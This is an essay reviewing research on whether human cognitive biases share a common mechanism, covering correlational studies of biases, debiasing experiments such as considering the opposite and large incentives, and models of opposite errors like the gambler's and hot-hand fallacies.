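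Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 young adults several tests of reasoning. One had problems like Linda's. In another, participants read a stereotypically male description of someone from a group of, say, 996 women and 4 men, and judged which sex the person was more likely to be. The third was the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. These tests had loadings of 0.86, 0.57 and 0.33, respectively, on one factor.

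| Pair of tests | Loadings multiplied | Observed correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linda-type problems and stereotypes | 0.86 × 0.57 = 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Linda-type problems and cards | 0.86 × 0.33 = 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Stereotypes and cards | 0.57 × 0.33 = 0.19 | 0.19 |

Three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so this near-perfect match isn't evidence that there is only one factor. It takes at least four tests to find out whether one factor is enough.

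Burgoyne and colleagues also used a fourth test, with problems like the one about the rare disease. People who did better on the other three tests, and on tests of intelligence, gave answers that were further from the correct ones. Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that one could take this as evidence against a general ability to be rational, and they left the test out of the factor.

Two tests of "base-rate neglect" ranked people in opposite directions. The scoring may partly explain this. In one problem the correct answer is 67%. Someone who ignores the base rate and says 99.5% is off by 32.5 points, while someone who has no idea and says 50% is off by only 17. Other ways of scoring gave similar results, though.

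The Linda-type problems and the stereotype problems have different names, but scores on the two correlated at 0.49. Their reliabilities were only 0.69 and 0.46, and correcting for this raises the correlation to 0.49 / √(0.69 × 0.46), or about 0.87. Corrections this large are imprecise, but the result makes sense if both errors come from judging by resemblance, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed.

### Biases that barely correlate

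Teovanović and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against a general tendency to be biased. They tested 243 students for anchoring, overconfidence, hindsight bias, base-rate neglect, outcome bias, the sunk cost effect and belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. All seven biases appeared, and every test except the one for hindsight bias had a reliability above 0.70. But the correlations between biases were below 0.20. Correcting for measurement error would raise a correlation of 0.20 between two tests with reliabilities of 0.70 to only 0.29, so poor measurement within the sitting can't explain the weak correlations. An exploratory analysis produced two factors, but Teovanović and colleagues doubted that these were robust.

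Aczel and colleagues tried to make such comparisons fairer. They rewrote 13 well-known tasks as decisions that a manager might face and gave every question four answers, so that guessing was equally likely to succeed on each. They also tried to make each wrong answer reflect only the intended bias. They produced two versions with different wording and recruited 1,279 people, mostly Hungarian students, each of whom took one version. The two versions produced quite different factors.

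According to Berthet, the total scores on the two versions had reliabilities of 0.37 and 0.23. With 13 questions of equal weight, this implies average correlations between questions of only about 0.04 and 0.02. Each bias had just one question, so we can't tell from the total scores whether the correlations are this low because the biases are unrelated or because a single answer is a very noisy measure.

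In a second study with 527 people, Aczel and colleagues used three original versions of the task for each of seven biases and again got inconsistent results. The cover story and answer format seem to affect the results a good deal. This makes it hard to count mechanisms, because it suggests that even one named bias may not be a single measurable tendency.

Kakinohana and Pilati (2023) provide less direct evidence in *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*. They tested 409 Brazilians for anchoring, framing, outcome bias and the certainty effect, in which a drop in probability matters more if it starts from certainty. People who valued independent thought were less prone to anchoring but not to the other three biases. If one process caused all four biases and was weaker in these people, they should have been less prone to the other three as well.

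### Studies that find some common structure

Other researchers have found that people who do well on one test of bias tend to do well on others. The best-known evidence comes from a set of tests of adult decision-making competence by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues. It covers framing, sunk costs, overconfidence, consistency in judging risks, knowledge of social norms and the ability to apply a decision rule. Some researchers have argued that one competence underlies performance on these tests, much as general intelligence underlies performance on IQ tests. People with higher scores also report fewer of the kinds of bad experiences that poor decisions cause, even when researchers control for reasoning ability.

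But only about half of these tests measure familiar biases, and the rest measure knowledge and skill. *Individual differences in decision-making* (Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle, 2022) added four tests of heuristics and biases to the original six. The original six could still be combined into one reasonable overall score, but two factors fitted all ten tests best. Berthet and colleagues interpreted these factors as missing mindware and false mindware, two of the causes of error in Stanovich's taxonomy.

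Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2022), in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, found in two studies that one factor described the results best but accounted for only a modest part of the variation. They concluded that the tasks have "very little in common". Grimm and Richter (2024), in *Rational thinking as a general cognitive ability*, were more positive. Their results from 299 people on four tests supported a general factor as well as specific ones. Among the 191 students in the sample, rational thinking predicted academic success even after accounting for reasoning ability.

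The choice of tests may explain much of the difference between these conclusions. Grimm and Richter measured cognitive reflection (solving puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem), belief bias, ratio bias (paying too much attention to the top number of a fraction) and reasoning through alternatives. All four require people to think a problem through, and at least three require them to resist a tempting wrong answer. Teovanović and colleagues included biases such as anchoring and outcome bias, whose tests don't involve solving a puzzle.

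Economists have surveyed a broader range of people. In *We are all Behavioral, More or Less*, Stango and Zinman (2020) measured 17 biases in 845 American adults twice, three years apart, which allowed them to correct for measurement error. The average correlation between biases was 0.13. Within six groups of theoretically related biases, such as three kinds of overconfidence, the average was 0.25.

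The typical person in their survey had 10 of the 17 biases. This shows that biases are common, but not that they go together, because people could easily have ten unrelated biases. The standard deviation of the number of biases was about 20% of the mean, or roughly 2. If each person had an independent 10 in 17 chance of having each bias, the standard deviation would also be about 2. (Since some biases are more common than others, independence would actually give slightly less variation, which leaves room for weak correlations.)

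Stango and Zinman first reduced 29 measures, including some of personality and cognitive skill, to eight factors. In the published version of *We are all behavioral, more or less*, they reduced 20 measures of biases and preferences to four factors, covering beliefs, decision quality, patience and attitudes to risk. The number of factors evidently depends on what goes into the analysis, so it doesn't measure how many mechanisms there are. But neither analysis produced a single factor. *Econographics*, by Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, also found that 21 economic behaviours in a sample of 1,000 Americans formed six groups, and that no common theory fitted all the patterns.

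Some pairs of biases do correlate strongly. Dean and Ortoleva's *Is it All Connected?* (2015), which tested 190 people for 11 behaviours, found this for loss aversion and the endowment effect. Economists often explain the endowment effect by loss aversion, since selling something means losing it, so they would expect this correlation.

### Intelligence, numeracy and reflective thinking

Biases could correlate simply because some people are better at solving problems. In the study by Burgoyne and colleagues, the factor for the three rationality tests correlated strongly with general intelligence (0.54). The two were clearly not the same, though, because a model that treated them as identical fitted the data much worse.

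Teovanović and colleagues found only weak correlations, below 0.25, between individual biases and intelligence. This is compatible with the result from Burgoyne and colleagues, who correlated what several tests had in common, which removes most of the effect of luck and everything specific to one test. Their tests were also all logical or probability problems with a correct answer.

Intelligence could account for roughly half of the weak correlation between biases. In Stango and Zinman's survey, the average correlation between cognitive skills and biases was −0.25. If every bias had exactly this correlation with cognitive skills, and nothing else connected them, any two biases would correlate at (−0.25) × (−0.25), or about 0.06, compared with the 0.13 that Stango and Zinman found. This estimate is rough because some biases don't follow the pattern. People with better cognitive skills were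 *more* averse to losses and to uncertain odds, which doesn't fit well with the idea that all biases are failures of intelligence.

In the two studies by Erceg and colleagues, the factor was most closely related to numeracy, the ability to work with numbers and probabilities, and to actively open-minded thinking, which includes being willing to consider evidence against one's own view. These two traits explained most of what the bias tasks had in common. So a person's general score on such tasks may largely reflect how well they handle numbers and how willing they are to question their first answer.

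Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds*, proposed that people give an answer once their confidence in it reaches a threshold. Suppose "10 cents" comes to mind for the price of the ball, and a person is 85% sure of it. If they need to be only 80% sure, they will give that answer, but if they need to be 95% sure, they will keep thinking and may find the right one.

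To measure these thresholds, the researchers had 250 students play doctors diagnosing an imaginary virus. After each diagnosis, the students said how confident they were and chose whether to treat the patient or order a blood test. Students did better on bias tasks if they reasoned better, were less confident in general and had higher thresholds. Once the researchers controlled for these three differences, the remaining correlations between the tasks were statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a sample of this size, a correlation below about 0.12 is hard to tell from zero, so the biases could still have a little more in common. But the result suggests that general caution and reasoning ability explain much of the connection between the tasks.

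*Joint Cognitive Models Reveal Sources of Robust Individual Differences in Conflict Processing* (2026) reports a similar finding for attention tasks such as the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of the letters when the word "RED" appears in green. General processes, such as how cautiously people responded, carried over from one task to another, but the processes for dealing with conflicting information were specific to each task. These tasks don't measure judgment, so the parallel is only suggestive.

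*The Role of Dispositional Intuitive versus Deliberative Thinking*, a preprint on samples of 1,071 and 480 people, reports a more direct test of the three original heuristics. People who scored well on cognitive reflection were more accurate on availability and representativeness tasks, and they adjusted further from anchors they had generated themselves. People's own ratings of how reflective they were predicted little or nothing. The biases barely correlated with each other. This is compatible with the cognitive reflection results because a weak common cause produces even weaker correlations between its effects, as in the calculation above.

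Tests of cognitive reflection are hard to interpret because their puzzles also require arithmetic. Someone can fail the bat-and-ball problem because they didn't stop to think or because they couldn't set up the calculation.

Genetic research has strengthened the case that intelligence matters to how prone people are to bias. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study suggesting that irrationality may just be another measure of lower intelligence. The University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* describes a link between genetic traits associated with intelligence and more accurate predictions. But shared genes could influence performance on reasoning tests in many ways, including through education, so these findings don't identify the process that goes wrong in any particular bias.

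Intelligence also seems to give little protection against myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of one's own opinions. Burgoyne and colleagues cite earlier research in which this bias, unlike many others, was unrelated to cognitive ability. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025), a factor that included cognitive reflection and open-mindedness was linked to being better at telling true information from false, but not to how far people favoured information that suited their side. These findings are fairly good evidence that protecting one's beliefs and failing to solve a problem are different tendencies.

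### Is confirmation bias one tendency?

A universal mechanism should at least hold together within a single named bias. Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle (2024), in *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias*, tested this with 200 people and nine tasks. They measured three components of confirmation bias (searching for information, weighing it and remembering it) in each of three experimental set-ups, or paradigms:

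- *Cards.* People test a rule, such as that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Turning over a card with an odd number could disprove the rule, but turning over one with an even number couldn't.
- *Number sequences.* People try to discover an opponent's rule by proposing sequences of three numbers.
- *Interviews.* People choose questions to find out whether someone has a certain trait, such as emotional stability.

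In one item on the web page *Confirmation bias 2 4 6 task*, participants suspect that the rule is "a sequence of even numbers" and say whether they would try 2-4-6 and 3-5-7. Choosing only 2-4-6 scores 1, and choosing both scores 0. Trying 2-4-6 can still be useful, because the answer "no" would disprove the suspected rule. The score therefore measures a preference for confirming examples, which is often but not always a mistake.

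*On a generality of confirmation bias* (Teovanović and Berthet, 2024) gives detailed results for 200 people on the same nine tasks. In the weighing tasks, participants judged which pieces of evidence were informative, and in the memory tasks, they said which outcomes they had seen before. On average, they chose 69.1% of the confirming options and 48.1% of the disconfirming ones. The bias appeared in seven tasks, but not in the two where people weighed or remembered information about the interviews.

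The 36 correlations between tasks ranged from −0.10 to 0.66. Grouping them by what the tasks had in common gives these averages:

| What the two tasks share | Number of pairs | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The component (for example, both test memory) | 9 | 0.30 |
| The paradigm (for example, both use cards) | 9 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 18 | 0.16 |

A person's bias therefore carried over slightly better from cards to number sequences than from searching to remembering. But the difference depends on one unusually high correlation, 0.66, between how people weighed evidence about cards and how they weighed evidence about sequences. Without it, the average correlation between cards and sequences would be 0.26, the same as between searching and remembering.

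The average correlation across paradigms also differed among the three components. It was 0.46 for weighing evidence, 0.25 for memory and 0.20 for searching. People who looked for confirming cards were only slightly more likely than others to propose confirming sequences, with a correlation of 0.16, or 0.20 after correcting for unreliability.

These two papers draw different conclusions from what seem to be the same data. Berthet and colleagues emphasize that each component showed some consistency across paradigms, and infer a common factor "at least to some extent". They were partly testing whether the tasks measure a preference for confirmation or something else that resembles it. Teovanović and Berthet emphasize the separation between components. A model with three related factors, one per component, fitted clearly better than a one-factor model. Adding a general factor didn't improve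 the fit, so they describe confirmation bias as an umbrella term for several tendencies.

The statistics favour three components over one, but they don't rule out a general tendency. The three-factor model already lets the components correlate, and a general tendency would show up in those correlations, so an added general factor had little left to explain. The design may also have exaggerated the separation between components. Tasks for the same component used the same type of question, and participants did them in a block, first searching, then weighing, then memory.

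If the three components are fairly separate, "belief-consistent information processing" is more likely to be more than one process. However, these tasks used rules about cards and numbers, which participants had little reason to care about. People might be much more consistent when defending their politics or their opinion of themselves.

Some evidence suggests that a preference for confirmation can carry over between very different situations. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (2026) measured how much people changed their expectations after a surprise. People learned more from experiences that matched what a cue had led them to expect than from those that didn't. Those who showed this bias more strongly in a task about pain also tended to show it more strongly in a task about mental effort. The relationship was only moderate, but learning from experience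 may be closer to everyday life than choosing cards.

### A shared process can leave scores unrelated

Two biases can depend on the same mental process and still be almost uncorrelated across people, if the strength of that process varies little from person to person. Similarly, gravity is involved in both dropped cups and falls on ice, but it pulls on everyone equally, so the people who drop cups need not be the ones who slip. Suppose the size of each bias equals the strength of the shared process multiplied by something specific to the task, such as how firmly a person holds the relevant belief. If the strength of the process has a standard deviation of 5% of its average, and the task-specific influences vary independently with standard deviations of 50%, the two biases will have a correlation of about 0.01, even though neither would exist without the shared process. If the strength of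 the process also varied by 50%, the correlation would be about 0.44.

Low correlations are therefore good evidence against a process that differs a lot between people and affects many biases in a similar way, but weak evidence against one that almost everyone has to the same degree. They don't favor this second possibility over separate mechanisms, so anyone who defends it needs other evidence.

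### A correlation can appear without a shared bias

A statistical factor common to several bias tests is not necessarily a mechanism that produces biases. Suppose a fifth of the people in an online survey click through it without reading. On each of two tests, the careless people average 50% and the rest average 80%, with a standard deviation of 15 points within each group. Even if scores on the two tests are unrelated within each group, they will correlate at about 0.39 in the whole sample. Differences in reading skill or statistical training could have the same effect.

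Stango and Zinman measured how much effort people put into the survey. Effort, cognitive skills, personality and demographics together explained little of the variation in biases. This makes it less likely that carelessness produced most of their results, but the correlations they were trying to explain were small.

### What each theory predicts

Theories based on noise make the clearest prediction. If noise is a stable feature of a person's memory or perception, people who have more of it should show more of every bias it causes. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) adds that they should score lower on tests of cognitive ability. It cites Augenblick and colleagues, who found that people with high scores on cognitive reflection learned more from strong evidence and less from weak evidence than others did. In Oprea's experiments, people with low scores had more of the biases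 that prospect theory describes. Costello and Watts found that students with more noise made more of two kinds of probability error. All three results fit the prediction. But if each person has different amounts of noise in different parts of memory, as Hilbert's account allows, the correlations between biases could be close to zero.

The cognitive miser idea also predicts a general factor, since people who dislike effort should take shortcuts on every kind of task. The studies of reflective thinking support a weak version of this prediction. Resource-rational theories are harder to test this way, because the sensible amount of effort depends on how long a task takes and how serious a mistake would be, and both can differ between tasks for the same person.

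Collins's complaint about the wrong standard could be right even if biases don't correlate, and it is also compatible with the link to numeracy. If researchers score many tests by the rules of probability, people who have learned those rules will do better on all of them, whatever causes other people's mistakes.

If people use a toolbox of separate rules, their scores on bias tasks should correlate weakly overall and more strongly between tasks that call for the same rule. Researchers have found roughly this pattern for Linda-type problems and stereotypes. But pluralists seldom specify in advance which tasks call for the same rule, and it is easy to propose a rule once the correlations are known.

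Simon and Read's account of coherence could be consistent with low correlations between biases, because it doesn't require people to differ in how strongly their networks settle. Oeberst and Imhoff, however, predict higher correlations between biases that rest on the same belief. The low correlations in Teovanović and colleagues' study are little evidence against this prediction, because only one of the seven biases they tested, outcome bias, is among the 17 that Oeberst and Imhoff try to explain. A proper test would measure several biases for each belief, with enough questions to make every score reliable, and how strongly people hold each belief.

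## Whether one intervention changes many biases

Low correlations between biases can't rule out a shared process that is about equally strong in everyone, but an experiment can detect one. If a single process produces both anchoring and hindsight bias, weakening it in a random half of the participants should reduce both biases in that half, even if people hardly differed beforehand. Suppose that, on average, people move 40% of the way to an anchor and rate an outcome 20 percentage points more predictable once they know it. If both figures are proportional to the strength of one process, weakening that process by a quarter should lower them to 30% and 15 points.

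Experiments also avoid a problem with correlational studies, in which careless participants can make two unrelated biases correlate. Random assignment puts about the same number of careless participants in each group, so they are unlikely to explain why the groups differ.

If an intervention changes one bias but not another, psychologists call the result a dissociation. It suggests that the biases have at least partly separate causes, although the second bias may just be harder to change or measure. A double dissociation, in which one intervention changes only the first bias and another changes only the second, is more convincing because it can't be explained simply by one bias being harder to change or measure.

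Even when one intervention reduces two biases, they may not share a mechanism, because the intervention may affect each bias in a different way. Opening a window clears smoke from a room and also cools it, but the smoke and the heat may have different sources.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that several biases in social judgment arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 participants in all. One examined biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it agrees with one's opinion, as people did in the 1979 death penalty experiment. Participants had to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite. The other experiment examined the one-sided questions people ask when testing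 an idea about a stranger's personality. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced the bias more than a request to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Both instructions make it obvious that the experimenter wants less bias, so a wish to please the experimenter doesn't easily explain the difference.

In 1988 Arkes and colleagues tested a similar remedy for hindsight bias on 194 neuropsychologists, who read a case history and estimated the probability of each of three diagnoses. Some were first told which diagnosis was correct and asked what probability they would have given it without knowing. Fewer of this group showed hindsight bias if they also listed a reason why each diagnosis might have been right. Roese and Vohs (2012) also conclude in a review that considering other causal explanations for an outcome can reduce the bias.

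Merely warning people about hindsight seems to do much less. *Hindsight bias*, an online essay, describes an experiment about a city that took no precautions against a flood. Of the participants who didn't know whether there had been a flood, 76% thought it too unlikely to justify precautions. Of those who knew a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. A third group also knew about the flood, and their instructions told them to avoid hindsight bias, but 56% still found the city negligent.

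Anchoring shows the same contrast between warnings and counterarguments. In 1996 Wilson and colleagues found that it persisted when they warned people about it, told them which way it would distort their answers or offered a prize for the best estimate. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler and colleagues therefore tried counterarguments. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 mechanics and car dealers, supposedly to ask whether a dent was worth repairing. He told some that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 German marks and others that it should sell for 5,000, then asked what they thought it was worth. With half of them, he first said that a friend considered his figure too high (or too low) and asked for arguments against it.

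| | Average estimate after 2,800 | Average estimate after 5,000 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No counterarguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Counterarguments | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Counterarguments shrank the gap by two thirds. But each group had only 15 experts, and the difference between the two gaps was only just statistically significant.

A much larger experiment has since found a smaller but clear effect. In *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues asked 1,221 British public employees how many days their colleagues should get to answer a citizen's email, and what performance rating an employee deserved. Each question came with a high or a low anchor. Some participants had to give two reasons why the anchor was wrong. This reduced the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups from 20.0 to 13.8 days for the emails, and from 18.6 to 9.8 points out of 100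 for the rating. The scenarios were fictional, so the effect on real appraisals could differ.

Researchers have reported similar benefits for other biases. In 1980 Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people became less overconfident about an answer after listing arguments against it. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which considering the opposite reduced framing effects. Oeberst and Imhoff regard results like these as further evidence that the biases share a process, belief-consistent information processing.

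### Removing a bias or outweighing it

Mussweiler and Strack ran a second experiment that makes this inference look doubtful. They asked 31 students how likely it was that Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, and that Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. Each student saw an anchor of 20% for one question and 80% for the other, and was told the numbers were random. Then some students listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't happen, and some listed none. The table gives their average estimates in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

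| Arguments listed | After 20% | After 80% | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.39 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| For the event | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Against the event | −0.67 | −0.26 | 0.41 |

The arguments moved the estimates up or down, but they didn't reliably change the gap between the estimates of students who saw different anchors. The smaller gap in the last row could easily be chance, since each group had only about ten students. Considering the opposite means arguing for the event after seeing 20% and against it after seeing 80%. When students did this, the arguments more than cancelled out the anchor, and those who had seen 80% gave lower estimates (−0.26) than those who had seen 20% (0.12).

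Considering the opposite may work by giving people reasons that outweigh a bias, whatever caused it. Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge that it can also distort an accurate judgment. If it does work by outweighing biases, its success with several of them shows that people's judgments respond to reasons, which is a much weaker conclusion than that the biases have the same cause.

The number of reasons also matters. In a 2002 experiment by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, listing two reasons reduced hindsight bias but listing ten didn't. The usual explanation is that people who struggle to find reasons against something take the difficulty as a sign that it was right. The remedy therefore seems to work in at least two ways, through the content of the reasons and through how easily they come to mind.

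Mussweiler and Strack chose counterarguments because of their theory that an anchor makes people think of facts that fit it. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of the main findings behind that theory. Counterarguments could reduce anchoring even if the theory were wrong, so the fact that they work is only weak support for it.

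### A month's income for a right answer

If people make errors because they don't want to think hard, a large enough reward should reduce all of these errors. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions on one bias with no bonus. They then answered two questions on another bias, with a chance to win either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30 or $130). The larger sum was more than the median student's monthly income.

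The students were given anchors, problems about base rates, the Wason card task and puzzles like the bat and ball. For the base-rate and card tasks, there was an abstract version and one that earlier research had found easier. With the large bonus, students spent 39% longer on the questions on average, so the money did make them work harder. It had much less effect on how many they got right:

| Task | Correct with small bonus | Correct with large bonus | Largest plausible improvement |
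| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bat-and-ball puzzles | 38% | 48% | 18 points |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | 8% | 4 points |
| Base rates, easier version | 25% | 33% | 18 points |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | 14% | 3 points |
| Cards, easier version | 59% | 62% | 14 points |

The last column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Anchoring didn't weaken either. Raising the anchor by 10 units increased students' estimates by about 4.9 units with the small bonus and 5.1 with the large one.

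Only the improvement on the puzzles was statistically significant, but the large bonus's effects on the two easier versions are too uncertain to show that it helped more with the puzzles than with every other task. The contrast with the abstract versions is clearer. Performance rose by about 10 points on the puzzles but fell by 3 on the abstract base-rate problems and by 5 on the abstract card tasks. These differences of about 13 and 15 points are each roughly two and a half standard errors. This is a fairly clear dissociation between errors that people can catch by checking their first answer and errors on problems they don't know how to solve.

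The idea that people are cognitive misers explains the first kind of error but not the second, which looks more like what Stanovich calls missing mindware. Enke and colleagues similarly conclude that people often lack "the right way of looking at the problem". The students didn't seem to realize they lacked it, since their average confidence on the card tasks was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7. Experts also expected the bonuses to help more than they did. A group of 68 economists and students trained in experimental economics predicted that performance would improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

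It is hard to believe that the students stopped because more thought was no longer worth the effort, as a resource-rational theorist could say. Among students with the same bonus, each extra minute on a problem was associated with about a one-percentage-point higher chance of getting it right. Since only one of the two questions counted, an extra minute on one of them was worth 0.5 × 1% × 13,000, or 65 shillings, about a sixth of the median student's daily income. Perhaps the extra minutes helped only the students who already knew a method, but in that case the others lacked knowledge.

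Enke and colleagues also think their results contradict Lieder and colleagues' cost model, in which people adjust further from an anchor when errors carry larger penalties. But in the bus experiment, people lost points for every unit of error, so each bit of adjustment could reduce the penalty. The Nairobi students won the bonus only if they were within two units of the correct answer. If they had little idea how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, they had little to gain from changing their answer from 80 to 70. The Nairobi experiment is good evidence that money alone doesn't eliminate anchoring, but weaker evidence against the model.

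### Less time, more distraction and easier wording

If a bias comes from saving effort, making it harder to think should increase it. Experiments have tested this for anchoring by adding mental load with a distracting second task, and their results conflict. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, found that load strengthened the effect of anchors supplied by the experimenter. *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024) found no effect of load, but its three replications had only 657 participants, which may have been too few to detect a modest effect. The metastudy therefore deserves more weight for supplied anchors. It also found that a debiasing treatment reduced anchoring, while incentives made little or no difference. Telling people which way to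 adjust also had little or no effect, which counts against Simmons and colleagues' attempt to explain the effects of both supplied and self-generated anchors by one adjustment process.

Time pressure seems to affect anchoring differently from people's attitudes to gains and losses. It strengthened the usual attitudes in Kirchler and colleagues' research but didn't strengthen anchoring in Röseler's later studies. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different participants and deadlines. A proper test would give the same people both tasks and check that the deadline interrupted their thinking equally in each.

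The best evidence that two biases change together comes from making problems more complicated. When Enke and Graeber made problems more complicated, people's lottery prices and their estimates about the bags of balls both became less responsive. Noise would explain both changes, but so would people deliberately choosing a safe middle answer.

Changing the format of a problem can improve people's answers much more than offering them money. In one of Enke and colleagues' abstract base-rate problems, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and is wrongly positive for 9.6% of healthy women. The easier version gave the same information as numbers of women, with a diagram. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive, as do 95 of the other 990. This makes it easier to see that only 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer,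 or about 8%. Averaged over all levels of pay, 11% of answers to the abstract base-rate problems were roughly correct, compared with 26% for the easier ones.

The easier card task also replaced an abstract rule about numbers and colours with the familiar rule that anyone drinking alcohol in a bar must be at least 18. Correct answers rose from 14% to 57%.

The two changes have little in common except that both helped, so it would be a mistake to count them as one intervention that reduced two biases. The easier base-rate problem organized the numbers, while the easier card task let people use what they knew about bars. Without a bonus, students also took longer over the easier base-rate problems than the abstract ones (425 seconds against 335), but less time over the easier card task (113 against 181), though they may have spent some of the extra time on the base-rate problems reading the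 diagram.

### Which combinations are missing

Putting the results in one table shows how patchy the evidence is. A dash marks a combination that none of these experiments covered.

| Bias or error | Considering the opposite | Warning or request to be fair | Large reward | Deadline or second task | Easier format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | Smaller | Little or no change | Little or no change | Mixed results | — |
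| Hindsight bias | Smaller | Little or no change | — | — | — |
| Biased assimilation | Smaller | Less effective than considering the opposite | — | — | — |
| Overconfidence | Smaller | — | — | — | — |
| Gain and loss framing | Smaller | — | — | Larger | — |
| Base-rate neglect | — | — | No clear change | — | Smaller |
| Card task errors | — | — | No clear change | — | Smaller |
| Bat-and-ball errors | — | — | Smaller | — | — |
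| Conjunction fallacy | — | — | — | — | Smaller |

Only 17 of the 45 combinations have a result. Studies of considering the opposite mostly cover different biases from studies of rewards or formats, and anchoring is the only bias with results for both counterarguments and large rewards. The results for considering the opposite look consistent, but none cover base-rate neglect, the card task, the conjunction fallacy or the puzzles, where evidence for a single mechanism is most needed.

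One of the missing combinations, considering the opposite on bat-and-ball puzzles, would be especially informative to test. Large rewards reduce errors on these puzzles but do little for anchoring, while considering the opposite reduces anchoring. If considering the opposite didn't help with the puzzles, this would be a double dissociation, and it would be hard to attribute both errors to one process. If it did help, the different effects of rewards would still need an explanation. The remedy might also work differently on the two tasks, since looking for a reason why "10 cents" is wrong might help people with the puzzles by making them check the total.

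### Arguing against the belief itself

In the experiments on anchoring, hindsight and overconfidence, people argued against a particular number, outcome or answer. Oeberst and Imhoff instead propose having people argue against the general belief behind a bias. Before estimating how many people in her country support a four-day week, Anna would look for evidence that her own experience is a poor guide to other people's. This should reduce the false consensus effect and the other four biases that Oeberst and Imhoff trace to the same belief.

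Oeberst and Imhoff add that thinking harder might make biases worse, since people could spend the extra effort finding more support for what they already believe. The proposal was a prediction when they published it in 2023, and the experiments in the table don't test it. The work on biased assimilation comes closest, but biased assimilation is an example of belief-consistent processing rather than one of the 17 biases they derive from it.

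Such an experiment would also have to show that the instruction removed the bias rather than offsetting it with an opposite one. If Anna has just argued that she is a poor guide to other people, she may lower her estimate of how many agree with her because that seems to be the point. Researchers could check by including some questions on which people normally estimate their own side's support accurately. Those estimates should stay accurate if the instruction corrects one-sided thinking, but become too low if it only pushes estimates down.

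## Whether one theory can explain opposite errors without explaining everything

Some biases are opposites, so a remedy that pushes people's answers in one direction could reduce one bias and increase another. People give too little weight to new evidence when they show conservatism and too much when they show base-rate neglect. People who commit the gambler's fallacy expect a streak to end, while those with the hot-hand belief expect it to continue, as basketball fans often do after a player scores several times in a row.

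A theory that explains two opposite errors should predict which one people will make before anyone sees their answers. Otherwise it can explain whatever people do, which was Collins's complaint about the list of biases.

### How one belief can produce both errors about streaks

Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, derive both errors from the mistaken belief that luck evens out in the short run. Suppose 10% of basketball players are "hot" today and make 80% of their shots. The rest make 50%, whatever happened on the previous shot. Omar wrongly thinks an ordinary player who has just scored is due a miss and has only a 40% chance of making the next shot. He doesn't know which players are hot, so he tries to tell from their results.

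| Shots scored in a row | Omar's estimate for the next shot | Correct chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 46% | 55% |
| 3 | 57% | 59% |
| 5 | 70% | 66% |

Omar's estimate is too low after one successful shot, because he expects a miss, and too high after five. He thinks an ordinary player would score five in a row only 1.3% of the time, when the true figure is 3.1%, so he is too quick to conclude that this player is hot. If he were certain that no player could be hot, as a gambler might be certain that a roulette wheel can't be, he would make only the first error.

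Some evidence for this switch comes from outside the laboratory. Suetens, Galbo-Jørgensen and Tyran (2016), in *Predicting Lotto Numbers*, found that lottery players who changed their numbers tended to avoid those drawn the week before, but to favour those drawn often in recent weeks. In basketball it's less clear that the hot-hand belief is an error. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) showed that the best-known study of it had a statistical flaw, and that its data contained signs of real streaks once they corrected the flaw.

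### Putting two weights into Bayes' rule

The most general way to combine conservatism and base-rate neglect is to add two weights to Bayes' rule. The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the same as adding their logarithms. The weighted version is

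log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

In Bayes' rule, the weights a and b are both 1. A weight below 1 gives its source too little influence, and a weight of 0 gives it none.

In the cab problem, the prior odds that the cab was Blue are 15 to 85, or about 0.18, and the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.20, or 4. With a = b = 1, the formula gives the correct answer of 41%. With a = 0 and b = 1, it gives posterior odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, which is the answer people commonly give.

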